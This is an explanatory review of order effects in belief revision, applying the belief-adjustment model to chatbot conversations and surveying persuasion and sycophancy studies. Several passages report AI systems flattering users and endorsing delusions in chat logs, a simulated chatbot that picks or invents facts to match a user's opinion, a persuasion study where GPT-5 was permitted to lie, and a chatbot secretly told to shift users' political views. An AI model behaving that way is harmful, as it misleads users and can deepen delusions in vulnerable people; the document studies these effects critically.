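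Before practice, conflicting evidence produced a recency effect. Final belief that the aircraft was friendly was 41.9 out of 100 when the favourable item came first and 50.8 when it came last. The effect remained after one block of practice but was gone after the third. Over the same period, the students learned how common friendly aircraft were. In the group where friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile ones by three to one, the average belief before any evidence rose from 56.7 after the first block to 68.6 after the last.

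Wang and colleagues attribute the change to confidence, meaning how firmly someone holds a belief rather than how probable they think it is. A person can put the chance of something at 50% because they have no idea, or because they have seen a hundred cases and half turned out that way. The person with no idea will overreact to new evidence, and the other won't. In two of the three groups, the students' ratings did change significantly less in response to each item as they practised.

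The belief-adjustment equation can describe this if α and β, the sensitivities to negative and positive evidence, fall with practice. The gap between the two orders is proportional to α times β, so halving both would cut the gap to a quarter of its size. But the model doesn't explain why they would fall. It allows sensitivity to decline over a long series of evidence about one question, whereas here the decline carried over from one aircraft to the next. Wang and colleagues object that α and β merely name individual differences that nobody has explained.

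Practice does not always help, however. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments with almost the same task, in which people classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification and received feedback on their answers. Recency remained in both their decisions and their stated beliefs. It also appeared when one piece of information was a better guide than the other. The tasks were so similar that it is difficult to say why only one group of learners lost the effect.

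The evidence on professional experience is no clearer. Audit experience reduced recency in *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994), but the more experienced physicians were as susceptible as their colleagues. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts unexpectedly found that the order of the evidence affected experienced tax professionals, who ignored the client's preference, while inexperienced ones followed that preference and showed no order effect. Perhaps a novice who has settled on the answer the client wants isn't weighing the evidence closely enough for its order to matter. Years in a job may also be a poor substitute for the rapid feedback that Wang's students received, because a tax adviser may wait a long time to learn whether an interpretation was correct.

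### Steps on which nothing happens

In the model, every item shifts belief a little, but Benjamin cites several experiments in which a third to a half of participants did not change their belief after receiving a signal.

In *Belief adjustment* (2021), Henckel, Menzies and colleagues studied this inertia with 245 students. A computer picked one of two urns, with a 60% chance of picking the first. The first urn held seven white balls and three orange ones, and the second held three white and seven orange. The students saw eight balls drawn with replacement from the chosen urn, and after each draw they stated the probability that it was the first urn. They did this seven times, so each student had 49 opportunities to repeat the previous answer. Every draw was informative, so a Bayesian would repeat an answer only because of rounding.

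To describe the answers, Henckel and colleagues used what they call a double-hurdle model. The first hurdle is whether the person revises at all. Leaving out the terms for age, gender and the version of the task, it has this form:

probability of revising = Φ(δ + γ|z|)

Here z measures how far the evidence has moved the Bayesian answer since the person last changed their own answer. The constant γ is the effect of that evidence, and δ is the person's general readiness to revise. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability. The second hurdle is how far the person moves once they revise.

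The students revised about half the time, and when they did, they moved about 80% as far as Bayes' rule required. After one white ball, for example, the correct probability rises from 0.60 to 0.78, and a student who revised would typically go to about 0.75. Students who revised less often tended to make larger revisions. Distraction made students revise less often. The average student repeated an answer 18.7 times out of 49 in the basic version, and 27 times when the screen also offered an optional, unpaid counting task. Making the signals harder to read, by replacing each ball with a sum to check, raised the number of repeated answers from 18.7 to 22.8.

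Inertia should shrink order effects. The woman who read one good and one bad restaurant review had a final opinion that differed by 0.16 between the two orders. If she ignores either review, at most one adjustment remains and the order can't matter. If she ignored each review independently with probability one half, she would use both only a quarter of the time, and the average difference would fall to 0.04. An experiment that reported only averages would make her seem barely sensitive to order, even though order changes her final opinion by 0.16 whenever she uses both reviews.

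People who skip a step may still be keeping track of the evidence. In the belief-adjustment model, the current opinion sums up everything before it, so two people with the same opinion should respond in the same way to the same new item. Sarnoff tested this in the card-guessing experiment by showing participants the same next card after they had either reached a belief by seeing earlier cards or been given the same probability as a starting point. After sequences of four cards that ended with a supporting one, beliefs were on average 6.9 points higher than in the matched one-card problems, and 13.6 points higher in the version with stronger evidence. So people were using something besides their last rating. Sarnoff suggests that they considered the cards as a set, which would have been easy because the screen showed every card drawn so far.

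The order effect in this experiment also faded surprisingly quickly. With the weaker cards, one more supporting card reduced the 9-point gap to about 1 point. A first supporting card typically moved people from 50% to 60%, removing a fifth of their remaining doubt. If the next card had also removed a fifth, the contrast rule would have left a gap of about 7 points. A recent experiment by Kieren and colleagues, which Sarnoff cites, found the same overreaction to a card that broke a streak, followed by the same correction.

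### Whole messages and the passage of time

Persuasion researchers had studied order effects for decades before the 1992 model, usually with two complete speeches or articles on opposite sides of a question. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale collected much of the early work in a 1957 book, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Many of these studies found primacy, others found recency and some found neither, according to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*.

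Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing could account for some of the disagreement. They rearranged the transcript of a damages suit into two blocks, one with all the material for the plaintiff and the other with all the material for the defendant. People received the blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either immediately after the second block or a week later.

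| Time between the two sides | Time before the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear order effect |

Miller and Campbell started from the fact that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If a week separates the two sides and people judge right after the second, they remember the second well but have forgotten most of the first, so the second has more influence. If they judge a week later instead, they have forgotten much of both, and the difference is small. If the second side immediately follows the first and people judge a week later, they have forgotten both about equally, so any advantage of going first can appear.

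Memory may not fully explain this pattern. Miller and Campbell also measured what people remembered, and it did not account for the changes in opinion. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which people's beliefs were largely independent of the items they could recall, so someone can forget an argument and keep the opinion it produced.

The belief-adjustment model cannot account for effects of delay. Its equation counts items but not the time between them, so the second message has the same effect whether it arrives after a minute or after a week. Two long, conflicting messages are a short, complex series, so the model predicts recency for all four rows of the table, but only one row shows it.

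### Which predictions have held up

The model's most dependable prediction is recency when people judge a few conflicting items step by step. Jurors, auditors, physicians and students have all shown it, with materials ranging from detailed case files to coloured cards. In experiments that report the effect on a percentage scale, it is usually 8 to 10 points, though it was 19 for Qiao and Lagnado's jurors. The main exceptions are people who can explain the last item away and people who have had a lot of practice with feedback. The model can't predict the size of the effect on its own, because researchers have to estimate α and β from the same kind of data it is supposed to predict.

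The evidence for the other predictions is much less settled. Supporting evidence produced no order effect among the auditors but did produce one in the 1993 experiments. Asking for a judgement only at the end of the sequence has produced recency in some studies and no order effect in others. An experimenter who asks for a rating after every item may therefore create an order effect. To find out how people respond without these repeated ratings, the experimenter needs a comparison group that gives a rating only at the end.

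## What does it predict when a chatbot extends a user's idea step by step?

Hogarth and Einhorn wrote about people who receive evidence in an order that someone else has chosen. A chatbot user helps decide what evidence comes next, so applying the belief-adjustment model to a chat is an inference that isn't in their 1992 paper. Biswas and colleagues cite that paper in their study of people working with an AI system over many rounds, but the evidence in their study was the system's record of successes and failures, whereas in a chat it is what the system writes.

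### Turning a chat into a series of evidence

The model applies to a single fixed claim that the person believes more or less strongly. For the bicycle mechanic with the repair-van plan, that claim could be that the business will make money. It can't be "the idea", because every extension changes the idea. Suppose the chatbot adds five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Her confidence that all the claims are true should therefore fall as the chatbot adds more, even if her confidence that the business will make money rises.

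There are two problems with treating each chatbot reply as one item of evidence, though it is the obvious choice. A reply that praises the plan and then mentions the loan payments could be a single weak item, or a positive item followed by a negative one. Counting only replies also ignores the possibility that she persuades herself by typing out her own arguments.

Whether the mechanic judges step by step is harder to say. Adelman and colleagues say the model's prediction applies when people give a probability estimate after each piece of information, but she just types a message. She has probably taken a position on the last suggestion if she writes "yes, and I could service their delivery bikes too", but she may not have if she writes "go on". Even if she gave a rating, she might not have revised her opinion. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) has users report their expectations of an AI's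 correctness over successive encounters. It builds on the two-hurdle model of Henckel and colleagues to separate reports that don't change from reports that change too little.

Most chats are probably short by the 1992 definition, which sets the limit at 12 items. Among the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed, the median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven replies, though the longest had 5,067 messages. The replies are simple if they are one-line suggestions about a trade the mechanic knows well, and complex if they are several paragraphs about business tax.

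### Five extensions and a caution

Suppose the mechanic starts with a belief of 0.3 and receives five extensions, each of strength +0.2, which she encodes in evaluation mode with β = 1. Each extension removes a fifth of her remaining doubt, so her doubt falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.8^5 = 0.23 and her belief rises to 0.77. A single caution of strength 0.5, with α = 1, halves whatever belief she holds when it arrives.

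| Replies | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | |
| Caution first | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Caution fourth | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Caution last | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

The belief-updating model predicts that a warning lowers a user's final belief by 5 points if it comes at the start of the conversation and by 39 if it comes at the end. If the model is right, an opening warning might have little effect when the chatbot encourages the user for the rest of the conversation.

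The gap between putting the caution first and putting it last depends heavily on the constants α and β. It is 34 points when both are 1, which makes her as sensitive as the model allows, and 10 points when both are 0.5.

In the first row, where encouragement is uniform, the model predicts that her belief will drift up by 47 points, with no order effect. A test for order effects needs extensions of different strengths. With strengths of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, the model predicts that she will end at 0.78 whatever the order. Experiments outside chat have given this prediction mixed support.

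Uniform encouragement has a different effect if she uses estimation mode. If each reply alone would make her think the business had a 60% chance, five such replies would raise her estimate from 30% to 59%, and no number of them would raise it above 60%. If her belief levels off well short of certainty while the encouragement continues, she may be averaging the replies, although falling sensitivity to them could produce a similar pattern.

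When the replies are mixed, the model predicts recency because of the contrast rule. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) partly supports the rule. Participants judged images and then saw an AI's recommendation. They revised their beliefs most when it contradicted an extreme belief and least when it confirmed one, as the rule predicts. But they also revised little when they started with an intermediate belief, where the rule predicts a medium-sized change.

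Now suppose the mechanic reads six one-line messages and gives a single estimate at the end. If she weights them equally, their average value is (5 × 0.2 − 0.5)/6 = 0.083, and her estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.36 whatever the order. If the first message counts twice as much as each later one, she ends at 0.30 with the caution first and 0.37 with it last, which is a 7-point primacy effect instead of the earlier 34-point recency effect.

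The amount of drift may change too. With the caution removed, she reaches only 0.44 if she makes a single averaged judgement, compared with 0.77 if she revises after every extension. Asking for a rating each turn might therefore create some of the drift as well as the order effect. This assumes that she averages the messages. If she added up their values instead, she would be certain the business will make money.

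This weakening or reversal should occur only in short, simple exchanges. If the replies are several paragraphs long, the model predicts that she will keep a running opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, and that the recency effect will return.

In a long conversation, two parts of the model have opposite effects on the gap between caution first and caution last. After 20 extensions instead of five, the mechanic would be almost certain, so there would be more belief for a late caution to remove, and the gap would be 49 points. But if her sensitivity fell by 5% with every reply, the gap would be only 15. The model doesn't specify the rate of this decline, so we can't use it to predict how well a warning works after hours of encouragement.

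### Counting the same claim again

These calculations treat every extension as new evidence, but part of each extension repeats what the mechanic said. If all five replies contain the same argument in different words, she should count it once, which takes her from 0.30 to 0.44. The other 33 points of drift come from counting it four more times. Counting it once also shrinks the predicted order effect from 34 points to 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 points.

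An experimenter can't use the model to predict which will happen, because a reply has whatever value the user gives it. People are not very good at spotting this kind of repetition. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to neglect correlations between signals, and in which one person repeating an opinion could make it seem widely held.

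Their own experiments, from October 2026, show that language models can make the same mistake. They wrote artificial yes-or-no problems in which each prompt gave every source's past accuracy and stated whether a report was a new observation or a relay, meaning a report that only passes on an earlier one. Relays add no evidence, so the right answer stays the same however many follow. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on the correct probabilities for a sample of these problems. After eight relays, the models' answers had still moved by about 1.0 and 1.1 units of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A change of one unit moves a probability of 50% to 73% or 27%.

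In another test, two reports had the same author and content, but one was a copy and the other a new measurement. The models responded to this difference at only about 3% and 7% of the correct strength. A different training method rewarded them for keeping their answers steady after a relay and changing them by the right amount after new evidence. It cut the drift by about 90% and raised the response to the difference between copies and new measurements to nearly 80% of the correct strength. The models still responded to new observations about as well as before, so the training hadn't simply made them less likely to change their answers.

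Huang and colleagues then simulated a feedback loop. In each of three rounds, they added a report based on the model's own answer to the prompt, along with one to three relays from a simulated person, who passed on more when the model was confident. The new training reduced drift and the two other errors they measured by 65% to 91%.

No people took part, and the prompts labelled every relay, which an ordinary chat doesn't do. Still, the result suggests a problem that the belief-adjustment model leaves out. If the mechanic enthusiastically repeats the chatbot's idea about office contracts, the chatbot may treat her message as further support for the idea. Its next reply could then be more confident even though neither of them has learned anything.

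### When the chatbot selects the evidence

The belief-adjustment model describes how a user responds to a given series of replies. Chandra and colleagues instead explain drift by how the chatbot chooses each reply. In each round of their simulation, published in February 2026, the user voices an opinion drawn from her current belief, the chatbot replies, and she updates her belief as if the reply were impartial. Before replying, the chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true answer to her question. It can reply impartially, by reporting one of the two at random, or sycophantically, by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, which it may invent.

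The researchers varied the chance that a reply is sycophantic from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the false answer. They also tried two remedies: a chatbot that can report only true facts, and a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic.

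| Chatbot | User | Spirals compared with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unaware | More from 10% sycophancy upwards, reaching about half of conversations at 100% |
| True facts only | Unaware | Fewer than with invented facts, but still more from 10% upwards |
| May invent facts | Aware | More between 10% and 50%, with the rate declining from 60% |
| True facts only | Aware | More from 20% upwards |

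For comparison, they simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. When the user was unaware, this chatbot caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every level above zero. So false information was only part of the problem, and matching it to the user's opinion made things worse.

A little arithmetic shows why true facts are enough to mislead her. Only 40% of facts favour the false answer, but a fully sycophantic chatbot has two to choose from. When she voices the false opinion, it can find a fact to support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices the true one, it reports a misleading fact only if it has drawn two, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). If q is her belief in the false answer, the chance of a misleading reply is:

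0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This passes one half when q is about 0.71. A surplus of three misleading replies raises q from 0.50 to 0.77. After that, the average reply moves her further from the truth, even though every fact she hears is true.

In a live conversation with a fully sycophantic chatbot that may invent facts, early replies matter most. If we model the user's belief as a random walk under the published settings, she ends up on the side favoured by the first reply in about 74% of long conversations, which would look like primacy to an observer. Shuffling the finished transcript would still not change what an ideal Bayesian reader concludes, but a reader following the belief-adjustment model would show recency if the transcript contained conflicting replies.

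Both processes could occur in the same person. The chatbot's choice of replies could cause most of the mechanic's drift, while the contrast rule makes her overreact to the one caution it gave her. We then couldn't tell from the amount of drift or her final belief how much each process contributed. The ideal Bayesian was chosen as a favourable case, so if an ideal Bayesian can spiral, a user with ordinary lapses in reasoning should be at least as vulnerable.

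### When trust changes along the way

The aware user in the simulation holds two beliefs, one about the question and one about the chatbot. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely and updates that belief with each reply. If the chatbot agrees with almost everything she says, she notices and discounts its replies, so her belief about the question stays near 50%. Moderate sycophancy is more dangerous because it is harder to detect. Against an aware user, a chatbot restricted to true facts was more effective than one that invented facts, probably because selective truths are harder to detect statistically.

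The belief-adjustment model has no second belief of this kind, so it can represent a change in trust only by changing the value of each reply. If the mechanic begins to suspect flattery and each extension counts a fifth less than the one before, five extensions raise her belief to 0.66 instead of 0.77. But she could reasonably give a caution more weight after five compliments than at the start, because a warning from a known flatterer is surprising and perhaps especially credible. An experimenter would see a recency effect and might attribute it to the contrast rule, when the mechanic had actually learned something about the source.

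Real users don't all become suspicious. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy grew sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Trust may matter less than the simulation implies. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the main pattern of updating did not depend on whether people thought the AI was more or less accurate. Trust may also depend on order. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which people judging a sequence of evidence often gave most weight to the latest outcome, so a recent mistake by the chatbot might damage its credibility more than an old one.

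### What chat logs can show

The best evidence on how often chatbots extend a user's idea comes from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Moore and colleagues, whose study appeared in March 2026, found these users partly through a survey and partly through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They left out logs with no sign of delusional thinking, then used a language model to label each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as praising the user or claiming to be sentient.

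The chatbots offered praise or encouragement in 65% of their messages, summarised what the user had said in 36.3%, and attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. The researchers also report that the chatbots commonly rephrased and extrapolated something the user had said. When one user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

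That reply is close to an incremental extension, but the study doesn't report how often the pattern occurred. The 36.3% figure for summaries doesn't measure this, because the labelling rules excluded replies that went well beyond what the user had said. The figures are also rough. When the researchers checked 20 messages for each label, they agreed with 15 of the 18 that the language model had marked as encouragement, but only 3 of the 9 it had marked as summaries and 4 of the 13 it had marked as grand significance.

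Two of the 28 labels cover attempts to discourage self-harm or violence, but none covers cautions in general. We therefore can't tell from the counts whether these users received only encouragement or a mix of encouragement and caution. The belief-adjustment model predicts an order effect only if they received a mix.

Even perfect labels wouldn't show that order caused anything, because each conversation happened in only one order and nobody knows how it would have ended in another. Each message also depended on the ones before it. For example, conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to express it.

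*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 people to estimate how much each message that endorsed a delusion raised the odds of further endorsements. It modeled each message's influence as fading exponentially. Users' messages influenced the chatbot strongly at first, but this influence halved in 0.46 of a turn. The chatbot's influence on users started weaker and halved in 0.81 of a turn. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages took about 2.5 turns to halve and was, on average, the largest influence in the conversations.

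The fading looks like recency, since the newest message has the most influence, but the logs record only what users wrote, and someone can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up. The analysis also covers only endorsements, so it doesn't show how a correction affects the user at any position. The chatbot's long influence on itself also makes it harder to test the effect of moving a caution in a live chat. If an early caution affects later replies as an early endorsement seems to, moving it would change the content of those replies too.

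Mehta and colleagues point out that one side's messages can help predict the other's without causing them. A third factor, such as a user's worsening mental health, might affect both. An experiment that controlled the chatbot's behaviour would show whether its messages influence the user's, but deliberately drawing people into long delusional episodes would be unethical. Experiments on lower-stakes beliefs, such as whether a repair van would make money, avoid that problem.

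## When do people's beliefs move in conversations with chatbots?

A chat log shows when a user expressed a belief, which may be several messages after the belief changed. To find out when the belief changed, researchers have to ask people to rate it, either during the conversation or while rereading the conversation afterwards.

### Ratings after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people about their beliefs during the conversation, using an online platform called PersuasionTrace. (Jared Moore also led the study of the 19 users' chat logs.) Between January and May 2026, 255 people each had one conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5. They rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 at the start, after every message from the model, and at the end. The model argued against whichever side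 the person leaned towards. Its messages were at most 300 characters long, and it was allowed to lie.

In 106 of these conversations, people chose a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. These decisions resemble the bicycle mechanic's question about the repair van. On average, people moved towards the model's side, and they moved more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, but that comparison group had only nine people.

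The evidence on when beliefs moved comes from a different set of 84 people, who all discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" and each received four messages. Moore and colleagues used a standard statistical method to sort them into two groups by how their ratings changed over the conversation. Agreement ended about 4 points closer to the model's side in one group (44 people) and about 44 points closer in the other (40 people). In the 40-person group, agreement shifted early in the conversation, then moved partway back and levelled off.

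The method produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, in this case two, so the result doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say that the groups mainly reflect how far people moved overall, and that distinguishing finer differences in timing would take more data.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, October 2025) reports a steadier pattern. In the study, 480 people in Japan chatted with a program that urged them to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. A quarter of them chatted with this persuader alone. The rest were joined by a second chatbot, Yuu, which played a fellow target of the persuasion and raised doubts for the first two turns (a turn is a full round of messages). For two-thirds of the people in the groups with Yuu, its instructions changed at turn 3, and it began to agree with the advice. For the others, Yuu kept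 raising doubts to the end.

People who chatted with the persuader alone accepted the advice more as the conversation went on, but the increases from turn 3 to turn 4 and from turn 4 to turn 5 were too small to distinguish from chance. When Yuu gave in at turn 3, people's acceptance jumped at the same turn. When Yuu held out, acceptance did not rise reliably at that turn and grew more slowly throughout.

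Participants in this study did not drift back on average, unlike the people who moved a lot in PersuasionTrace. This may be partly because few people are against eating well, so participants had no strong opposing opinion to return to. The timing of the ratings may matter more. Sasaki and Inaba's participants gave their ratings after the conversation, by rereading each of their own messages and judging whether they had accepted the persuasion when they wrote it. By then they knew how the conversation had turned out, and a person who ended up agreeing may remember their opinion changing steadily. They also rated Yuu's acceptance in the same questionnaire, which could have encouraged them to place their own change of mind at the moment Yuu changed.

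### Why an early jump isn't necessarily primacy

Primacy and recency describe how an item's position affects the final judgement. A belief trajectory shows only when a rating changed, so a large early movement does not by itself establish primacy, nor a large late one recency.

The belief-adjustment model can predict a large early change without any order effect. Suppose someone's agreement with the claim about social media starts at 80, and each of four equally strong messages removes a fifth of what remains. The ratings go from 80 to 64, 51, 41 and 33. The first message lowers the rating by 16 points and the last by 8, because there is less agreement left to remove. The total drop of 47 points is close to the average for the people who moved a lot in PersuasionTrace. The model predicts the same final rating in any order, because all four messages argue against the claim.

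The drift back is harder to explain with the model. In evaluation mode, where people judge whether each item counts for or against a claim, another argument against the claim should never raise their agreement. In estimation mode, where they average the items, it could do so if a weak argument followed stronger ones. The replies people wrote between the chatbot's messages could also explain the drift, since someone who types out a defence of their original view may find it convincing. Part of the drift could also be regression to the mean, because people whose early ratings happened to overshoot were more likely to end up in the high-movement group, and their later ratings would then tend to fall back.

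If the drift is real, it counts somewhat against primacy, because some of the early messages' influence wore off. An early shift that lasted to the end would fit primacy better, and a large shift after the last message would fit recency better. None of these patterns would be conclusive, though, because in a conversation with a fixed order, position and content change together.

Imagine that the model opens with a large study and follows it with an anecdote, and that someone's agreement falls by 15 points after the study and by 5 after the anecdote. The study may simply be the better argument. Or people may pay most attention to whatever comes first. The table shows the falls that each explanation predicts:

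| Explanation | Study first, anecdote second | Anecdote first, study second |
|---|---|---|
| The study is more convincing | 15, then 5 | 5, then 15 |
| The first message gets more attention | 15, then 5 | 15, then 5 |

Both explanations fit the first order perfectly. Only the other order can distinguish them, and nobody in PersuasionTrace received it. The problem is worse with a live chatbot, which may use its best argument first and then answer objections, so that late messages differ from early ones in every conversation.

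Sasaki and Inaba's experiment comes closer to separating the effect of content from that of position, because they varied the content at one fixed turn. At turn 3, Yuu either agreed or kept expressing doubt, and people's acceptance rose sharply only when it agreed. The jump therefore came from what Yuu wrote, not from its position in the conversation. But because Yuu never began agreeing at turn 1 or turn 5, we don't know whether its agreement would have had a larger or smaller effect there.

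The final results of that experiment also show why a jump can be misleading. People whose companion doubted for two turns and then agreed had accepted the advice less during those two turns than people with no companion. Part of their jump at turn 3 may only have closed that gap. At the end, their attitudes to healthy eating had not changed reliably more than those of people who had chatted with the persuader alone. The clearest difference was that people whose companion doubted to the end changed least.

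One result from PersuasionTrace is relevant to the contrast rule, which says that negative evidence has more impact on a stronger belief. Of the 84 people who discussed social media, 54 started with an agreement of 65 or more, so most of them heard arguments against the claim. People who started with higher agreement were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot. The rule predicts this, but someone who starts at 95 also has more room to move down than someone who starts at 55.

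### How much a debate changes people's minds

Timing matters only if people's beliefs move. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people to consider everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children with GPS. About a third read a statement that opposed their view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side. In half of these debates, the model also had personal details about the user, such as age, occupation and general opinions.

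The researchers compared answers on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. To get the model's final position, they gave it the transcript and asked it for a rating.

| Condition | Average change in the person's answer | Average change in the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 0.75 | none |
| Debate | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debate with personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards the user's. In the ordinary debates, the average distance between their positions shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The chatbot usually ended near the middle of the scale instead of switching sides. Participants noticed that it had moved closer but underestimated how far.

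People's answers changed by nearly a point on average, even in the group that only read a statement, and 73 of the 166 people who debated reported a change of opinion. Debating instead of reading added only 0.12 points, a difference well within the range of chance. The experiment had no group that neither read nor heard an opposing argument, so we can't tell how much of the change either one caused. The averages also ignore direction, so a one-point move towards the model's side counts the same as a one-point move away from it.

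A change in the chatbot's position might matter more for the mechanic than a change in her own. If she argues for the van and the chatbot's replies gradually shift from sceptical to favourable, she may treat its agreement as a second opinion, when it mostly repeats her own. She could become much more willing to act on her belief in the business even if her rating of that belief stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at when positions changed, using another model, GPT-4.1, to label whether each side's position had shifted from one of its messages to the next. The labels agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time. Shifts became rarer as the debates went on. The share of turns with a shift fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the chatbot, and from about turn 21 both sides rarely changed position.

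This fits the belief-adjustment model, in which people become less sensitive to new evidence over a long series. But the decline has at least two other possible explanations. Only some of the debates lasted more than 20 turns, and the people who kept going that long may have been the more stubborn ones. Also, a chatbot that has moved halfway towards the user's position argues less hard, so its later messages may contain less that could change the user's mind.

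### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A ten-minute debate is a poor model of influence that builds up over weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a much longer experiment, published in November 2026 as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and a choice of two commercial models, and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups.

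For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups had the normal chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated subject.

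The eight weeks of hints moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. (The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are.) On a five-point scale, the effects were 0.05 and 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated one question as a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The hints would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21.

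The effect of the open conversation and Jiang and colleagues' result can both be right if reading an argument changes people's minds about as much as debating it. Velez and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with a chat about something else, while Jiang and colleagues compared such a conversation with a written argument. Jiang and colleagues' groups were also too small to reliably detect an extra effect of almost half a point from debating.

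The hints had little effect mainly because they were rare and short. Even though the researchers chose a subject that touches on work and money, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the group never encountered it. Five weeks in, only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to every user's home screen. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

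The hidden instruction rarely made the chatbot argue its assigned side, but that only partly explains the small average effect. Among people for whom it did so in at least one conversation, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations. This is twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Time may explain part of the remaining gap. People answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, but some had seen their last hint weeks before. When Velez and colleagues looked only at people who had an opening for such a conversation in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14, compared with 0.087 for openings in the last seven days. This suggests that the effect fades quickly, in which case the latest mention would count most. But the researchers chose these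 periods after seeing the data, and people who chat about economics the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

A side experiment shows that subtler persuasion can work when people discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it more favourably to some than to others. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. So the effect of a single conversation can last, at least when the whole conversation is about the subject.

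### What this means for fears of gradual influence

The experiment is fairly good evidence against a strong version of the common fear that a company could quietly steer millions of users through remarks too small to notice. The researchers picked an issue on which people don't have firm views, gave users time to get used to the chatbot, and deliberately created openings for such remarks. The effect was still tiny, and users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A more forceful approach might work better, but it would also be easier to detect.

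The evidence on whether small influences add up is weaker. Weekly surveys showed no sign of growing effects, but they used only one question, and none of the weekly differences was distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues also compared people who seemed likely to give the chatbot many chances to persuade them with those who seemed likely to give it few. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. But if every such conversation had the same small effect, we would expect the two groups to differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

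We can't infer much from the small effect of the hints about basic income about what happens when someone returns to their own plan every evening and the chatbot takes it a little further each time. The mechanic's conversations are all about the van, so she doesn't need to wait for an opening. Her chatbot agrees with her, while the one in the experiment argued against people's views. Each addition to her plan also builds on what she said a moment ago, whereas days of recipes and travel plans separated the hints.

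The other studies don't fill this gap. The chatbot tried to change the user's position in PersuasionTrace, the debates and the open conversations about basic income. Sasaki and Inaba's persuader encouraged habits that most people already approve of, but it pursued its own goal instead of following the user's ideas. An experiment on incremental extension would need to let the user set the direction.

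### Early mistakes and trust

No published experiment seems to have randomised the order of a chatbot's turns and measured what human users believed at the end. A search of recent preprints found studies that randomised the order of other things. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people discussed a set of companies with an AI that argued for a particular ranking. The researchers randomised the order of the material in the same way in every condition, because they were testing whether personalisation made a difference. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each person completed ten tasks in random order, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with a more sycophantic one and some without any, but the person and the chatbot determined the order of messages within each conversation.

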